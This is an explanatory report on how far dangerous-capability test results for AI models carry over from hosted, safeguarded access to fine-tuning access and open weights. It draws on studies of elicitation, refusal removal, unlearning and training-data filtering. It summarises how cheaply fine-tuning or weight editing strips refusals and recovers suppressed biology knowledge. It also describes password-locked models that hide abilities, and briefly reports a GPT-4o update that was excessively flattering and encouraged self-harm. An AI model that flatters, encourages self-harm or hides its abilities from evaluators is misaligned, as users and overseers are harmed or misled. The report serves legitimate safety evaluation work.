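# When a dangerous capability test result stops applying: hosted models, fine-tuning access and open weights

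## Access regimes, capability thresholds and test results

AI developers test new models for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon or break into computer networks, and compare the results with limits set in advance. Suppose a company tests a new model and finds it below the limit for biology. The company then sells access through a hosted service, where the model runs on the company's own machines and customers send it requests over the internet. The model declines requests that look dangerous, and separate filters block some of the harmful answers it still produces. Eight months later, the company wants to publish the model's weights, the numerical parameters that determine how a model generates its outputs. Anyone could then download the model and run it on their own hardware. Nobody has retrained the model since the tests. How far can the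 company rely on the original test report when deciding whether to publish the weights?

Whether a dangerous capability test result still applies after the weights leave the company depends on what the testers measured and which of their test conditions no longer hold. An *access regime* is the set of conditions under which people can use a model. It covers what they can do to the model and which safeguards and monitoring limit them. A *below-threshold result* is a finding that a model did not reach a danger threshold under the test conditions. Developers usually report such findings in a *model card* (or system card), the document they publish with a model to describe it and its test results. Some also write a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting.

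### The High threshold for biology

A *capability threshold* is the level of dangerous ability at which a developer's own policy requires stronger safeguards. For example, under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches the "High" threshold for biology if it can give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats.

A novice here is anyone with a basic relevant technical background, so a former biology student fits the definition better than a working virologist. Known threats exclude newly designed pathogens, which fall under a higher threshold, "Critical". Help is counterfactual to the extent that it goes beyond what the same person could have done without the model, and OpenAI's baseline for that comparison is unlimited access to the tools of 2021. This differs from *marginal risk*, the risk a release adds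 to what existing models and tools already make possible. A model could be High against the 2021 baseline and still add little marginal risk today if equally capable models are already free to download.

The threshold reflects a concern that more people could attempt an attack. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* warns that models could help people with minimal expertise to recreate biological threats, and adds that access to laboratories and materials remains a barrier, though not an absolute one. OpenAI may still deploy a model that reaches High, but only with strong safeguards against misuse and tighter security around the model itself. A below-threshold result can therefore be the reason a developer never built those protections. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, repeats the threshold's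 definition as "Tier 2".

A threshold of this kind concerns what the model can do. OpenAI uses a separate report to assess how well the safeguards hold. When the company revised its framework in April 2025, it stopped judging safeguards by rerunning capability tests on the safeguarded model, an approach it called flawed.

### What a capability test measures

Testers rarely observe directly whether a model would help a novice get further towards a weapon. They mostly rely on proxies, which are sets of questions and tasks built around the steps that hold novices back. For each proxy, OpenAI sets an "indicative threshold", a score that suggests the model may have reached the capability threshold. It can add slower evidence, such as laboratory studies or probing by outside experts. An internal committee then weighs the scores and any other evidence and judges whether the model has reached the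 capability threshold.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) illustrates how much test conditions matter. One of its four tests for the High threshold consists of 60 unpublished multiple-choice questions about tacit laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting. The indicative threshold, taken from experts' consensus answers, is 80%. Astra scored 63.33%, but it declined to answer many questions or answered them only in part. When OpenAI counted all of those as correct, the score rose to 90.00%.

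The second figure is an upper bound, because Astra might have got some of the withheld answers wrong. If the percentages come from a single pass through the test, they correspond to 38 and 54 correct answers, with the threshold at 48. Astra would then have reached the threshold by knowing 10 of the 16 answers it withheld, but nobody can tell from the test whether it did. On the other three tests, the same adjustment raised the scores, but two were above the threshold either way and one was below it either way. OpenAI treats the model as High as a precaution. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tested Astra independently, left refused questions out of the count. Its method gives an estimate rather than an upper bound like OpenAI's, but it assumes that the refused questions were no harder than the rest.

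A cleaner solution is to test a *refusal-free version* of the model, which almost never declines a request on safety grounds. Developers often call it "helpful-only". Using one is part of *elicitation*, the attempt to draw out a model's full ability in a test through prompts, tools, repeated attempts or further training. To approximate everything that its assumed attacker could extract, OpenAI aims to use the most capable settings, a version with negligible refusals, and the best available scaffolds, which are programs that let a model use tools and work through a task in stages. Elicitation can also include *adversarial fine-tuning*, which means training a model further, as an attacker would, to remove refusals or raise dangerous ability. OpenAI calls this malicious fine-tuning, and its framework bases the choice of methods on the access that attackers will have.

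Capability tests establish only the minimum a model can do, however hard the testers try. OpenAI regards any one-time elicitation as a lower bound on what may emerge in real use, because scaffolds and prompting techniques keep improving after the test. A low score can mean that the model lacks the ability or that the testers did not find it.

### Four access regimes

The table sets out the main regimes from the tightest to the loosest.

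| Access regime | What the user can change | What the developer can still see | Can the developer withdraw access? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguarded API | The requests, plus any settings and tools on offer | Requests, answers and patterns of use across accounts | Yes, for one account or for everyone |
| Hosted access with relaxed safeguards for vetted users | The same, with fewer refusals and blocks on approved work | The same, plus the user's identity and stated purpose | Yes, under the terms of access |
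| Fine-tuning access | The model's behaviour, through training on the user's own data | The training data, the resulting model and its later use | Yes, because the weights stay with the host |
| Open weights | Everything, including the weights and all surrounding software | Public copies and indirect signs of use | No |

An application programming interface (API) lets one program send requests to another. With a *safeguarded API*, users send requests to a model that the developer hosts, and the developer controls the weights, filters, monitoring and user access. For Astra, OpenAI runs a fast classifier over every conversation to find messages related to biology or cybersecurity. A second model, trained to reason about the safety policy, then blocks high-risk answers. OpenAI further reviews accounts that repeatedly trigger the monitors and can remove their access.

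Under the second regime, the developer loosens some of these blocks for people it has checked. OpenAI asks applicants for a verifiable identity, an institutional affiliation and a research purpose in its form, *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*. Customers may use the programme only for approved work and must report suspected misuse within 24 hours, and OpenAI may suspend or end access at its sole discretion. Monitoring continues, and the highest-risk kinds of help remain blocked.

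*Fine-tuning access* is a hosted service that lets customers train the model further on their own data without receiving the weights. The customer uploads example prompts with the desired answers, and the host adjusts the model to match. OpenAI's guide *Supervised fine tuning* sets a minimum of 10 examples and reports improvements with 50 to 100. On its Azure cloud, Microsoft automatically screens the uploaded data, stops the job if it finds harmful content above a set severity, and tests the finished model before the customer can deploy it. A determined customer may get past such screening. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) lists the reliable detection of disguised harmful training data as an open problem.

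Hosts can also close a fine-tuning service. In May 2026, OpenAI announced that it would restrict self-serve fine-tuning. According to a post on its developer forum, *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*, existing customers can start new training jobs until 6 January 2027, and models they have already tuned will run until OpenAI retires the underlying model.

*Open weights* means the release of a model's parameters for anyone to download, run and modify. People often call such models "open source", but Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, point out that most developers withhold the training data and code. The framework, which the Beijing-based organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI produced jointly, also lists the reasons for publishing weights: outside researchers can inspect the model, hospitals or firms can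 run it without sending sensitive data elsewhere, and smaller companies can build on it.

The order in the table is rough. Relaxed safeguards may give users more dangerous help than a fine-tuning service does, but they are available to fewer people, whom the provider knows more about. Some arrangements fall between the table's categories, such as downloads restricted to approved users.

### Where the safeguards sit

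Whether a safeguard still works after the access regime changes depends largely on where it runs. Some safeguards, such as input and output filters, monitoring, identity checks and account bans, are outside the model. The developer runs them on its own servers, so a person who has downloaded the weights can use the model without them. A developer can publish a filter alongside the model, which helps honest users avoid accidents, but Casper and colleagues describe disabling it as trivial. Account bans have no effect because a downloaded model can be used without an account.

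Refusals are different because they are trained into the weights, so anyone who downloads the model gets both the refusals and the means to remove them. Casper and colleagues report that even defences designed to resist tampering have withstood only around several hundred steps of adversarial fine-tuning (a step is one small update of the weights) when attacked by people other than their inventors. People have already published thousands of text models tuned specifically to disable safeguards. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that training on ordinary, harmless datasets can also weaken refusals, even without bad intent. They also note that one skilled team can remove a model's refusals and repost it for people without those skills to download. The computing power needed to modify the largest models limits who can remove the refusals, but not who can benefit once the modified model is posted.

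A third kind of protection is to filter hazardous material, such as dangerous biology, out of the training data, so that an attacker has to supply the knowledge instead of uncovering it in the model. This is the most durable of the three. In work that Casper and colleagues review, filtered models withstood thousands of steps of fine-tuning, and one filtering method used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training. But filtering seems to work for whole scientific domains and much less well for niche topics or for general dispositions such as toxicity. One attempt, on OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss, was ineffective. A filtered model could also still answer questions about biological threats when researchers gave it a textbook or paper containing the answer. Thousands of fine-tuning steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, so the main obstacle for an attacker could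 be finding suitable data, and nobody has yet established how large an obstacle that is. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) also judges filtering more robust than safeguards added later, and calls the techniques for open-weight models immature overall.

For the company with the eight-month-old report, publishing the weights removes the external safeguards at once, and the refusals last only until someone trains them away. Any gaps the company created in the model's knowledge last longer. OpenAI sorts its defences against malicious users by what they achieve: the model resists misuse, monitors catch it, or only trustworthy people get access. Open weights rule out the second and third, and leave only the resistance to misuse that withstands retraining.

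Publishing a model's weights is also irreversible. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and outside evaluators found the new version excessively flattering and prone to encouraging self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, the larger gpt-oss model, which was being downloaded more than 3 million times a month when their paper was written. OpenAI could stop distributing that model, but it could not withdraw or change existing copies, and a corrected version would help only where people chose to install it.

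The consequences of an error in the original test therefore depend on whether the weights are public. If someone discovers a better elicitation method next year, the developer of a hosted model can test again, tighten the filters or withdraw the model. Once the weights are public, the same method works on every existing copy, and the developer can do little more than warn people.

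## What a below-threshold result shows about looser access

A test score depends on what the testers could do to the model. Someone who can only send requests to a hosted service, whether a tester or an attacker, may get a lower score from a model than someone who can also retrain it. It helps to distinguish the score the testers reached from the score the best possible attack would reach.

### The best score an attacker can reach

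The score on a single test, such as a set of questions on laboratory troubleshooting, is the share of tasks that the model completes. A *move* is anything an attacker can do to raise that score, such as rewording a request, trying again, connecting a search tool or training the model on new data. S(R) is the highest score an attacker with fixed skill, money and time can reach using the moves that access regime R allows.

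Suppose a loose regime allows every move of a strict one and some others besides. The best attack under the strict regime is then still available under the loose one, and the attacker can at least repeat it. So S cannot fall as access loosens:

S(strict) ≤ S(loose)

An upper bound on a model's score under loose access also holds under stricter access. If a developer has good reason to believe that nobody holding the weights could get the model to score above 40%, it has equally good reason to believe that nobody using a safeguarded API could, since API users have fewer ways to raise the score. But a ceiling of 40% for API users doesn't limit the score that people who can retrain the model could reach. A result above a threshold does carry over to looser access, because a model that exceeds the threshold with its safeguards in place will also exceed it without them.

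In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) used eight methods to suppress hazardous biology knowledge in a small Llama model, then tried to recover it with five attacks through prompts and six that altered the model's weights or internal activity. Fine-tuning attacks generally recovered more than prompts did, so they gave a cautious estimate of what unfamiliar prompt attacks might achieve. The researchers compare this to designing buildings to withstand loads several times greater than expected. Prompt attacks, however, understated what tampering could recover. With the suppression method that performed best overall, the model scored 28% under the strongest prompt attack and 66% under the strongest tampering attack, on a test where guessing gets about 25%.

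The inequality has one exception. A hosted system may have something that the bare weights lack, such as a good search tool, a place to run code, or more computing power than a downloader can afford. A test on the bare weights could then understate what users of the hosted product can do. Testers can deal with this by giving the weights equivalent tools and computing power. The exception matters less to a company that is about to publish the weights of a model it already hosts, because if the hosted service stays open, publishing the weights only adds to attackers' options.

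### The score the testers measured

Nobody observes S(R) directly. Testers try some of the moves that a regime allows and record the best score they get, m(R). Apart from random variation, trying some of the moves cannot beat trying all of them, so m(R) is at most S(R). Combined with the earlier inequality, this gives:

m(strict) ≤ S(strict) ≤ S(loose)

A company that has tested its safeguarded API and wants to publish the weights knows the number on the left and needs the number on the right. The distance between them is the sum of two gaps:

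S(loose) − m(strict) = [S(loose) − S(strict)] + [S(strict) − m(strict)]

The first bracket is the access gap, which comes from the extra moves that looser access allows. The second is the elicitation gap, which comes from moves that were available to the testers but that they missed or did badly. Neither gap can be negative, so they can't cancel out. Testing under the looser regime removes the access gap but still leaves an elicitation gap.

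The elicitation gap alone can be very large. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) describes a test in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of buffer overflows, a common kind of memory error in software. With a new scaffold, the same model exploited 71% of them on a single attempt and 100% with repeated attempts.

A test under looser access can produce a lower score than a test under stricter access. On the original Llama model, before any suppression, Che and colleagues' best prompt attack scored 75% and their best tampering attack scored 71%. Someone who can tamper with the weights can also write prompts, so the true maximum under tampering must be at least as high as under prompting alone. Unless chance explains the difference, the tampering attacks fell short of what was possible. A sensible tester therefore carries forward the highest score from any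 stricter regime, even when a later test under looser access produces a lower one.

### Adding a margin

To claim that a model stays below a threshold T, a developer needs to show that

m(R) + margin < T

where the margin is at least as large as the elicitation gap and R is at least as loose as the planned access. METR (2024), a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous autonomous abilities, built this step into an example protocol. The developer adjusts the measured score for further elicitation, and only then compares it with the threshold. For a decision to open-source a model, METR says that the adjustment must take account of the fine-tuning that others might do.

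The protocol deals with random variation separately. A developer who wants to be 95% confident that a model is below a threshold has to repeat the tasks until the whole 95% confidence interval lies below it, with a correction for stopping early, or else treat the model as above the threshold. Repetition does not close the elicitation gap, because more runs with a poor prompt only give a more precise estimate of how the model performs with that prompt.

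Testers can argue for a margin by looking at why the model failed. In guidelines that accompany the protocol, METR (2024) separates "spurious" failures from "real" ones. Refusals are spurious because a small amount of fine-tuning would probably remove them, and so are failures caused by bugs in the test software. Testers should fix these failures and rerun the task, or count the run as a success. Wrong reasoning about a difficult technical concept is a real failure, and it stays in the score if it persists after an honest attempt to train or prompt it away. The margin has less to cover once these steps have dealt with the failures that are easy to fix. The testers then declare that they know of no easy way to improve the score dramatically and that their margin is sufficient. Ideally, a different team later tries to prove them wrong. METR described its recommendations as informed guesses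 not yet confirmed by experiment.

Developers can also estimate a margin from past gains. METR (2024) ran preliminary experiments on agents built from GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 to see how much a modest amount of extra work could improve them. *Forecasting future gains due to post training enhancements* expresses such gains as the multiple of training compute that would have produced the same improvement. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes a similar practice, in which developers set a safety buffer in "effective compute" or in months, and choose test scores that would indicate the model is still that far from the threshold.

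The margin's unit matters because ten percentage points can be a large difference in capability on one test and a small one on another. METR's protocol is meant to provide a more even scale. It groups tasks into levels by how long they take a person, with each level covering tasks about four times as long as the one before, and adds up the model's success rates across the levels to get L. The model's "horizon" in hours is 4^L / 60. With L = 3, the horizon is about one hour, and a margin of one level would treat the model as having a horizon of about four hours.

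Even with a good scale, it is hard to choose a number because the gains vary so much between models and tests. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) found that models scored substantially higher on cybersecurity, mathematics and other tests when they had a larger token budget, which let them read and write more text while working on a problem. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), however, one model gained almost nothing from a much larger budget on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) reports that success on Cybench rose with spending, but on a test of defensive security work the most expensive runs were not reliably the best. A curve that flattens out is some evidence that one method has reached its limit, but little evidence about what the next method could achieve. GPT-4 Turbo's jump from 5% to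 71% came from a new scaffold, and a margin based on more attempts with the old one might not have allowed for it at all.

The margin also depends on whom the developer is worried about. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, as summarised in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), requires elicitation that matches the capabilities of potential misusers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticised one framework for listing prompt engineering, fine-tuning and tool use without relating them to what attackers could do.

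An open-weight release needs a larger margin below the threshold than hosting does, because the developer can no longer tighten access if better elicitation methods appear. The same score could therefore be low enough for continued hosting but too high for an open release. Instead of choosing a numerical margin, OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as over the threshold as a precaution, because it could not rule out that the model was.

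Even a score far below the threshold is evidence of safety only if the developer can connect the test to the harm. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), which deals with cyberattacks, calls proxy tasks adequate only if a model's failure on them implies that the attack scenario in question is of no concern.

### Three versions of the model, three kinds of result

Two model cards can both report a below-threshold result and support quite different decisions, depending on which version of the model the testers used.

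| Version that scored below the threshold | Support for relaxing safeguards | Support for fine-tuning access | Support for open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguarded model | Little, unless the safeguards being relaxed played no part in the test | None | None |
| Refusal-free version | Good, with a margin for better prompts and tools | Partial: covers customers who remove refusals, but not training that adds ability | Partial, for the same reason |
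| Adversarially fine-tuned version | Good, if the testers also had the tools of the hosted service | Good, if their training was at least as strong as anything the service permits | Good up to the data, skill and computing power the testers used, with a margin for later methods |

If the test was run on a safeguarded model, the result applies to the model and its protections together. It can also apply to another product with the same protections, such as a new app that uses the same API. If the developer loosens a filter that was on during the test, users can do something the testers could not.

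A refusal-free version gives much better evidence about relaxed safeguards, because the testers met fewer blocks than even a vetted user would. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) relied on this reasoning in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* when they compared OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss with o3, a hosted model. They used a helpful-only version of o3 to approximate the most an attacker could get from the hosted version by tricking it into complying or splitting a harmful task into innocent-looking pieces. This assumes that removing the refusals did not make the model worse at the tasks. As a precaution, METR's guidelines suggest running several versions and using whichever scores highest.

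The label "adversarially fine-tuned" can refer to removing refusals or to raising dangerous ability. If the testers only removed refusals, their result belongs in the middle row of the table, whatever label the model card uses. A badly tuned model may also score lower than the original, and its low score is then evidence about the tuning.

### Refusals that look like inability

Some invented numbers make the difference between the rows concrete. Suppose a test has 1,000 tasks and the threshold is a score of 50%. A safeguarded model complies with 5% of the requests and succeeds on 60% of the tasks when it complies:

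0.05 × 0.60 = 0.03

Suppose a model refuses 950 of the 1,000 tasks in a test and completes 30 of the 50 it attempts, for a score of 3%. A second model attempts all 1,000 and also completes 30, so its reported result is identical. Without refusals, the first model would score 60%, provided it is as good at the tasks it refused as at the ones it attempted, while the second would still score 3%. If further training on relevant material then raised the first model's score to 75%, the original result, measured with safeguards in place, would have understated what the model could do with open weights by 72 percentage points.

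The assumption about refused tasks can introduce error. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025), which measures how much safeguards hold back open-weight models, uses the same kind of calculation. It multiplies a model's willingness to answer dangerous questions by its ability on related harmless ones, and warns that the result will be too high if models are worse at the dangerous questions. In the invented test, the model might have passed anywhere from none to all of the 950 tasks it refused, so its score without refusals could be between 3% and 98%.

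The 3% success rate may understate what an attacker can achieve, even through the safeguarded API. If each try at a task has an independent 3% chance of success, someone who tries 50 times has a 1 − 0.97^50, or about 78%, chance of succeeding at least once. Repeated tries only help an attacker who can recognise a correct answer. A host may also close the account long before the fiftieth try, whereas a person running downloaded weights can keep trying.

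When OpenAI prepared to release gpt-oss, one of its tests was Gryphon Free Response, which consists of long-form questions about five stages of creating a biological threat, from the initial idea to the release of the agent. A language model marks the answers against detailed rubrics. The version of gpt-oss intended for release scored 0 because it refused to answer, so the gap between its score and the approximate human expert baseline of 20% did not show that it lacked expert-level ability. Wallace and colleagues then trained a version to comply with harmful requests, search the web and do better at biology, and it passed the expert baseline.

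The fine-tuned model did better on the biology tests partly because it stopped refusing and partly because it became more capable, so a version that only stopped refusing might not have shown the full improvement. Passing one baseline did not put gpt-oss over the High threshold, because that judgement rests on several tests, and the fine-tuned model was still worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. Even so, the earlier score of zero was not useful evidence of what the model could do once people had the weights.

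Refusals do not explain every low score. On OpenAI's cybersecurity tests, gpt-oss never refused, and fine-tuning it for hacking barely helped. Its low scores there were much better evidence of low ability than low scores on tests where a model refuses. If the developer publishes the refusal rate for each test, it can therefore help readers of a model card judge whether a low score reflects low ability.

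### When the ability is truly absent

One objection is that a below-threshold result should hold under every form of access, because refusals can only hide an ability the model has. If a model lacks the knowledge needed to grow a dangerous virus, changing its filters or its customers will not supply it. Safety researchers call this an inability argument, which *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) defines as the claim that a system could not do the task even if nobody tried to prevent it. Developers at the time relied mainly on such arguments to say that their systems could not cause catastrophic harm.

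A model that lacks a dangerous ability will still lack it under looser access, as long as the weights stay the same and the user does not supply what is missing. Turning off a filter does not add to what the model knows. If testers worked hard with good tools and a version of the model that did not refuse requests, and still found no sign of the ability, the developer can reasonably apply that result to vetted users with relaxed safeguards. The result can also hold for fine-tuning access and open weights if adding the ability would take more data or computing power than the attacker has.

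But fine-tuning produces a new model, so the objection holds there only if the ability is absent from every model an attacker could make from the original. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) distinguishes further training that makes behaviour already within the model's reach more likely from further training that expands what the model can reach. Knowing the training method isn't enough to tell which has happened. Training on good enough examples can teach the model behaviour it would never have produced by itself, while reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, may only strengthen behaviour it could already produce.

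It is also hard to tell an absent ability from a hidden one, because both can produce the same score before training, as Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) point out in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*. A hidden ability may appear after very little training, so people with few resources could bring it out. Teaching the model a new ability takes more information, and the amount is easier to predict.

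To study the difference, they define a quantity called excess description length (EDL), which measures how much useful information a model has absorbed from n training examples:

EDL = (total loss on the n examples, each measured just before the model trains on it) − n × (the final model's average loss on new examples)

Loss is a penalty for giving the correct answer a low probability, and it can be measured in bits. Excess description length (EDL) adds up how much higher the model's loss was during training than at the end. If the training labels are random, EDL is close to zero, because nothing the model learns from them helps with new examples. Donoway and colleagues develop the idea through proofs and simplified models. Testers can take a rougher approach and fine-tune briefly on relevant examples. A sudden jump in the score suggests that the model already had the ability. If the score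 doesn't rise, they know only that this amount of training was not enough.

Models trained on filtered data come closest to truly lacking dangerous knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned filtered models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 305 million tokens of the kind of biology text that the filter had removed, which took around 17 hours on two high-end chips. The models still did poorly on the biology questions. This is good evidence that they would still lack the knowledge after their weights were published, at least against an attacker with similar resources. But an attacker could get around the filtering by giving the model a text that contained the answer, and none of the defences tested, alone or combined, withstood fine-tuning together with such texts. O'Brien and colleagues note that a model may add little in these cases, since people who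 can search for the text could read it themselves.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, found a less comforting result in smaller models, using medicine as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge. A model with about 1 billion parameters, trained on filtered data, needed further training on only 100,000 tokens of medical papers to predict such text as well as an unfiltered model. When they also trained the model against medical text at regular intervals during its original training, it needed about 20 times as many tokens (2.09 million), which is still only 0.010% of the number used in the original training.

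The two studies are hard to compare because O'Brien and colleagues tested whether larger models could answer questions, whereas Glarou and Jaggi's token counts refer to how well a model predicts medical text. A model might get better at predicting that text by picking up the vocabulary and style of medical papers before recovering many of the facts. Neither study tested the largest current models. Glarou and Jaggi say that fine-tuning can still teach the target knowledge and that the aim is to make this more expensive. A developer who makes an inability argument for open weights should therefore state how much training the testers tried, and on what data, before they concluded that the ability was absent.

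## How far scores rise when safeguards are removed or a model is fine-tuned

Several teams have measured access gaps by testing the same model under strict and loose access while keeping everything else the same. A little further training usually removed refusals or restored suppressed knowledge, often raising scores by tens of percentage points. Models that had never learned the sensitive material needed far more training to change. Models that were weak at long tasks could also improve a lot, but largely through methods that don't require the weights.

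### Prompting and fine-tuning the same model

Testers usually can't tell a hidden ability from an absent one. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) avoids this problem by using models trained to hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password. The ability is certainly there, but it is hard to bring out by prompting without the password. Fine-tuning on a few good worked examples was often enough to recover it, even when the examples came from a narrow part of the subject. Reinforcement learning, which only requires someone to judge the model's answers, also often worked but was less reliable. A password is an artificial way to hide an ability, so models that underperform for other reasons may respond differently.

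Che and colleagues studied a more realistic case, in which biology knowledge had been suppressed in a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. They used eight methods of "unlearning", which is further training meant to make a finished model lose particular knowledge. They saved versions at several stages and added one model published by another team, for a total of 65 versions to attack. They tested the models on the biology part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark, a set of multiple-choice questions about knowledge that is related to biological weapons but not itself dangerous. The original model answered 70% of the questions correctly. The best version from each unlearning method scored between 24% and 32%, which is close to guessing.

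The strongest prompt attacks raised those scores to between 27% and 39%. Tampering with the model raised the scores for seven of the eight methods to between 57% and 71%, which was 23 to 40 percentage points above the strongest prompt attack on each. The fine-tuning attacks used at most 16 steps and 128 examples, and a single step added more than 25 points for six of the methods. The eighth method, TAR, stayed at 36%, but it had badly damaged the model, which scored 0.12 on a conversation test, compared with 0.78 for the original.

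Fine-tuning was also more dependable than prompt attacks. On 64 of the 65 versions, the better of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best of five prompt attacks. That count fell to 60 when the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tried its own prompt attacks, which it had kept secret from most of the team. An evaluator who only fine-tunes will therefore sometimes miss a more effective prompt attack.

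These results come from one small model that already had the knowledge, so they show how easily further training uncovers suppressed knowledge, but not how easily it teaches something new. A model can also gain points on the test without knowing the answers. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP's biology questions. Some of the gain Che and colleagues measured may therefore reflect better guessing, although guessing by length alone could not produce their scores of 57% to 71%.

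### Why the gap widens with model size

For *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, researchers at FAR.AI compared refusals before and after removing safeguards from Llama-3 models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters and Qwen-2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion. They removed the safeguards either by fine-tuning on 51 harmful requests paired with compliant answers or by editing the weights directly, without training.

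The researchers measured knowledge and willingness separately. They tested knowledge with WMDP, a multiple-choice benchmark, and took the option the model rated most probable as its answer, so a refusal could not lower the score. To measure willingness, they used an automated grader to judge how often the model complied with 283 dangerous questions about biology. Most of the original Llama models complied with fewer than 5% of the questions, while versions with their safeguards removed complied with up to 95%. Removing the safeguards hardly changed WMDP scores, which rose with model size from about 55% for the smallest Llama model to about 85% for the largest.

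The toolkit's estimate of dangerous capability is the product of the two, so if knowledge stays the same, the safety gap is:

gap = knowledge × (willingness after − willingness before)

If removing safeguards raises willingness from 5% to 95% in both the smallest and the largest Llama model, the small model's score rises by 0.55 × 0.90, or about 50 percentage points, and the large model's by 0.85 × 0.90, or about 77 points. The large model's score rises more because its refusals hide more knowledge, although they are no easier to remove. A tester who saw only the safeguarded versions would give the two models almost the same score, 3% and 4%. In the real measurements, estimated dangerous capability likewise stayed roughly constant as the models grew when safeguards were in place, but rose with model size when they were removed.

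A small gap between a model's scores before and after its safeguards are removed can also mean that the safeguards were weak to begin with. Before any tampering, Llama-3.3-70B complied with many more dangerous requests than the other models in its family, so an attacker had less to gain by removing its safeguards.

The size of the gap is harder to interpret than the trend, because a model that guessed every WMDP answer would score 25% for knowledge and still have a gap of about 22 points. Guessing adds roughly the same amount at every model size, so it does not explain why the gap widens. The trend held in both model families, but two are too few to show that it is general.

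The method used to remove safeguards also affects how well the model performs. In most cases, fine-tuning lowered the quality of answers to harmless trivia questions by 10 to 30 percentage points, with smaller losses in larger models. Editing the weights had almost no such effect. Multiple-choice scores did not reveal the damage, so a tester who relied on them could mistake a badly altered model for the best an attacker could make. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) found that fine-tuned models can give incoherent answers to safety prompts and that automated judgements of such answers are unreliable. Conclusions about the effect of fine-tuning could change with the choice of benchmark or grader. *TamperBench* (2026), a toolkit for comparing attacks and defences, addresses part of the problem by measuring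 general ability as well as harmfulness after each attack.

### Models trained on filtered data

O'Brien and colleagues trained models of the same design from scratch on the same amount of text, with and without the filter, to isolate its effect. The filtered models withstood 10,000 steps of training on biology papers. They also kept their low biology scores after training on ordinary encyclopedia text, which quickly disabled circuit breaking, a defence that developers add to a finished model. Customers of a fine-tuning service could therefore disable circuit breaking without meaning to.

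Ten thousand steps is a lot compared with 16, but Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that one of these attacks took close to 10 hours on a single high-end chip and cost about $50. They also read the result less favourably than O'Brien and colleagues, who present 10,000 steps as an amount of training that the models resisted. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues describe it as about the amount needed to restore the lost performance. Building the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000, and O'Brien and colleagues suggest that collecting good data for an attack might cost tens of thousands of dollars.

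A more precise data filter can work better. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) compared removing individual tokens (words or parts of words) with removing whole documents, using medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject. After token filtering, the largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one 7,000th of the computing power. After document filtering, the fraction was about one 30th. An attacker needed 13 times as many tokens to undo the token filtering as to undo a leading unlearning method, but only 1.5 times as many to undo the document filtering.

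Maiwald and colleagues, mainly from UK AISI and the University of Oxford, tested training-data filtering in protein language models. These models learn from amino acid sequences much as chatbots learn from text, and biologists use them to predict, for example, the effect of a mutation. Developers usually publish the weights. Some developers leave viral proteins out of the training data because the models might help someone design a more dangerous virus. The team trained models with and without those proteins, using a common design called ESM-2 and sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters.

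Filtering reduced performance on viral proteins, and the reduction was greater in larger models. The team measured how well each model ranked the effects of mutations, using a correlation where 1 is a perfect ranking. From the smallest to the largest model, the correlation for viral proteins rose by 0.196 without filtering but by only 0.071 with it. On non-viral proteins, filtered and unfiltered models improved by almost exactly the same amount.

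Training the filtered models on the missing viral sequences undid the effect. At every size, they caught up with the unfiltered models at predicting hidden parts of viral proteins and, on average, at ranking mutations. The most expensive recovery, in the 3-billion-parameter model, took 12 to 20 hours on one H100 chip and cost $47 to $79. The viruses of most concern took less computing than some others. In the 650-million-parameter model, restoring performance on a list of especially dangerous pathogens took 1.2 to 1.7 exaFLOPs (one exaFLOP is 10^18 calculations), and other human-infecting viruses took no more than 0.6. A group made up of unclassified viruses and viruses that infect bacteria took 4.1 to 4.6. The dollar costs leave out the work of finding data, which is reasonable for proteins because most of the relevant sequences are public.

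The table sets out how much further training each kind of safeguard met, and what happened.

| Safeguard | Model | Further training | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals (*The Safety Gap Toolkit*) | Llama-3, 1 to 405 billion parameters | 51 examples | Compliance rose from under 5% in most models to as much as 95% |
| Unlearning (Che and colleagues) | Llama-3, 8 billion | At most 16 steps | More than 30 points returned for every method that had left the model usable |
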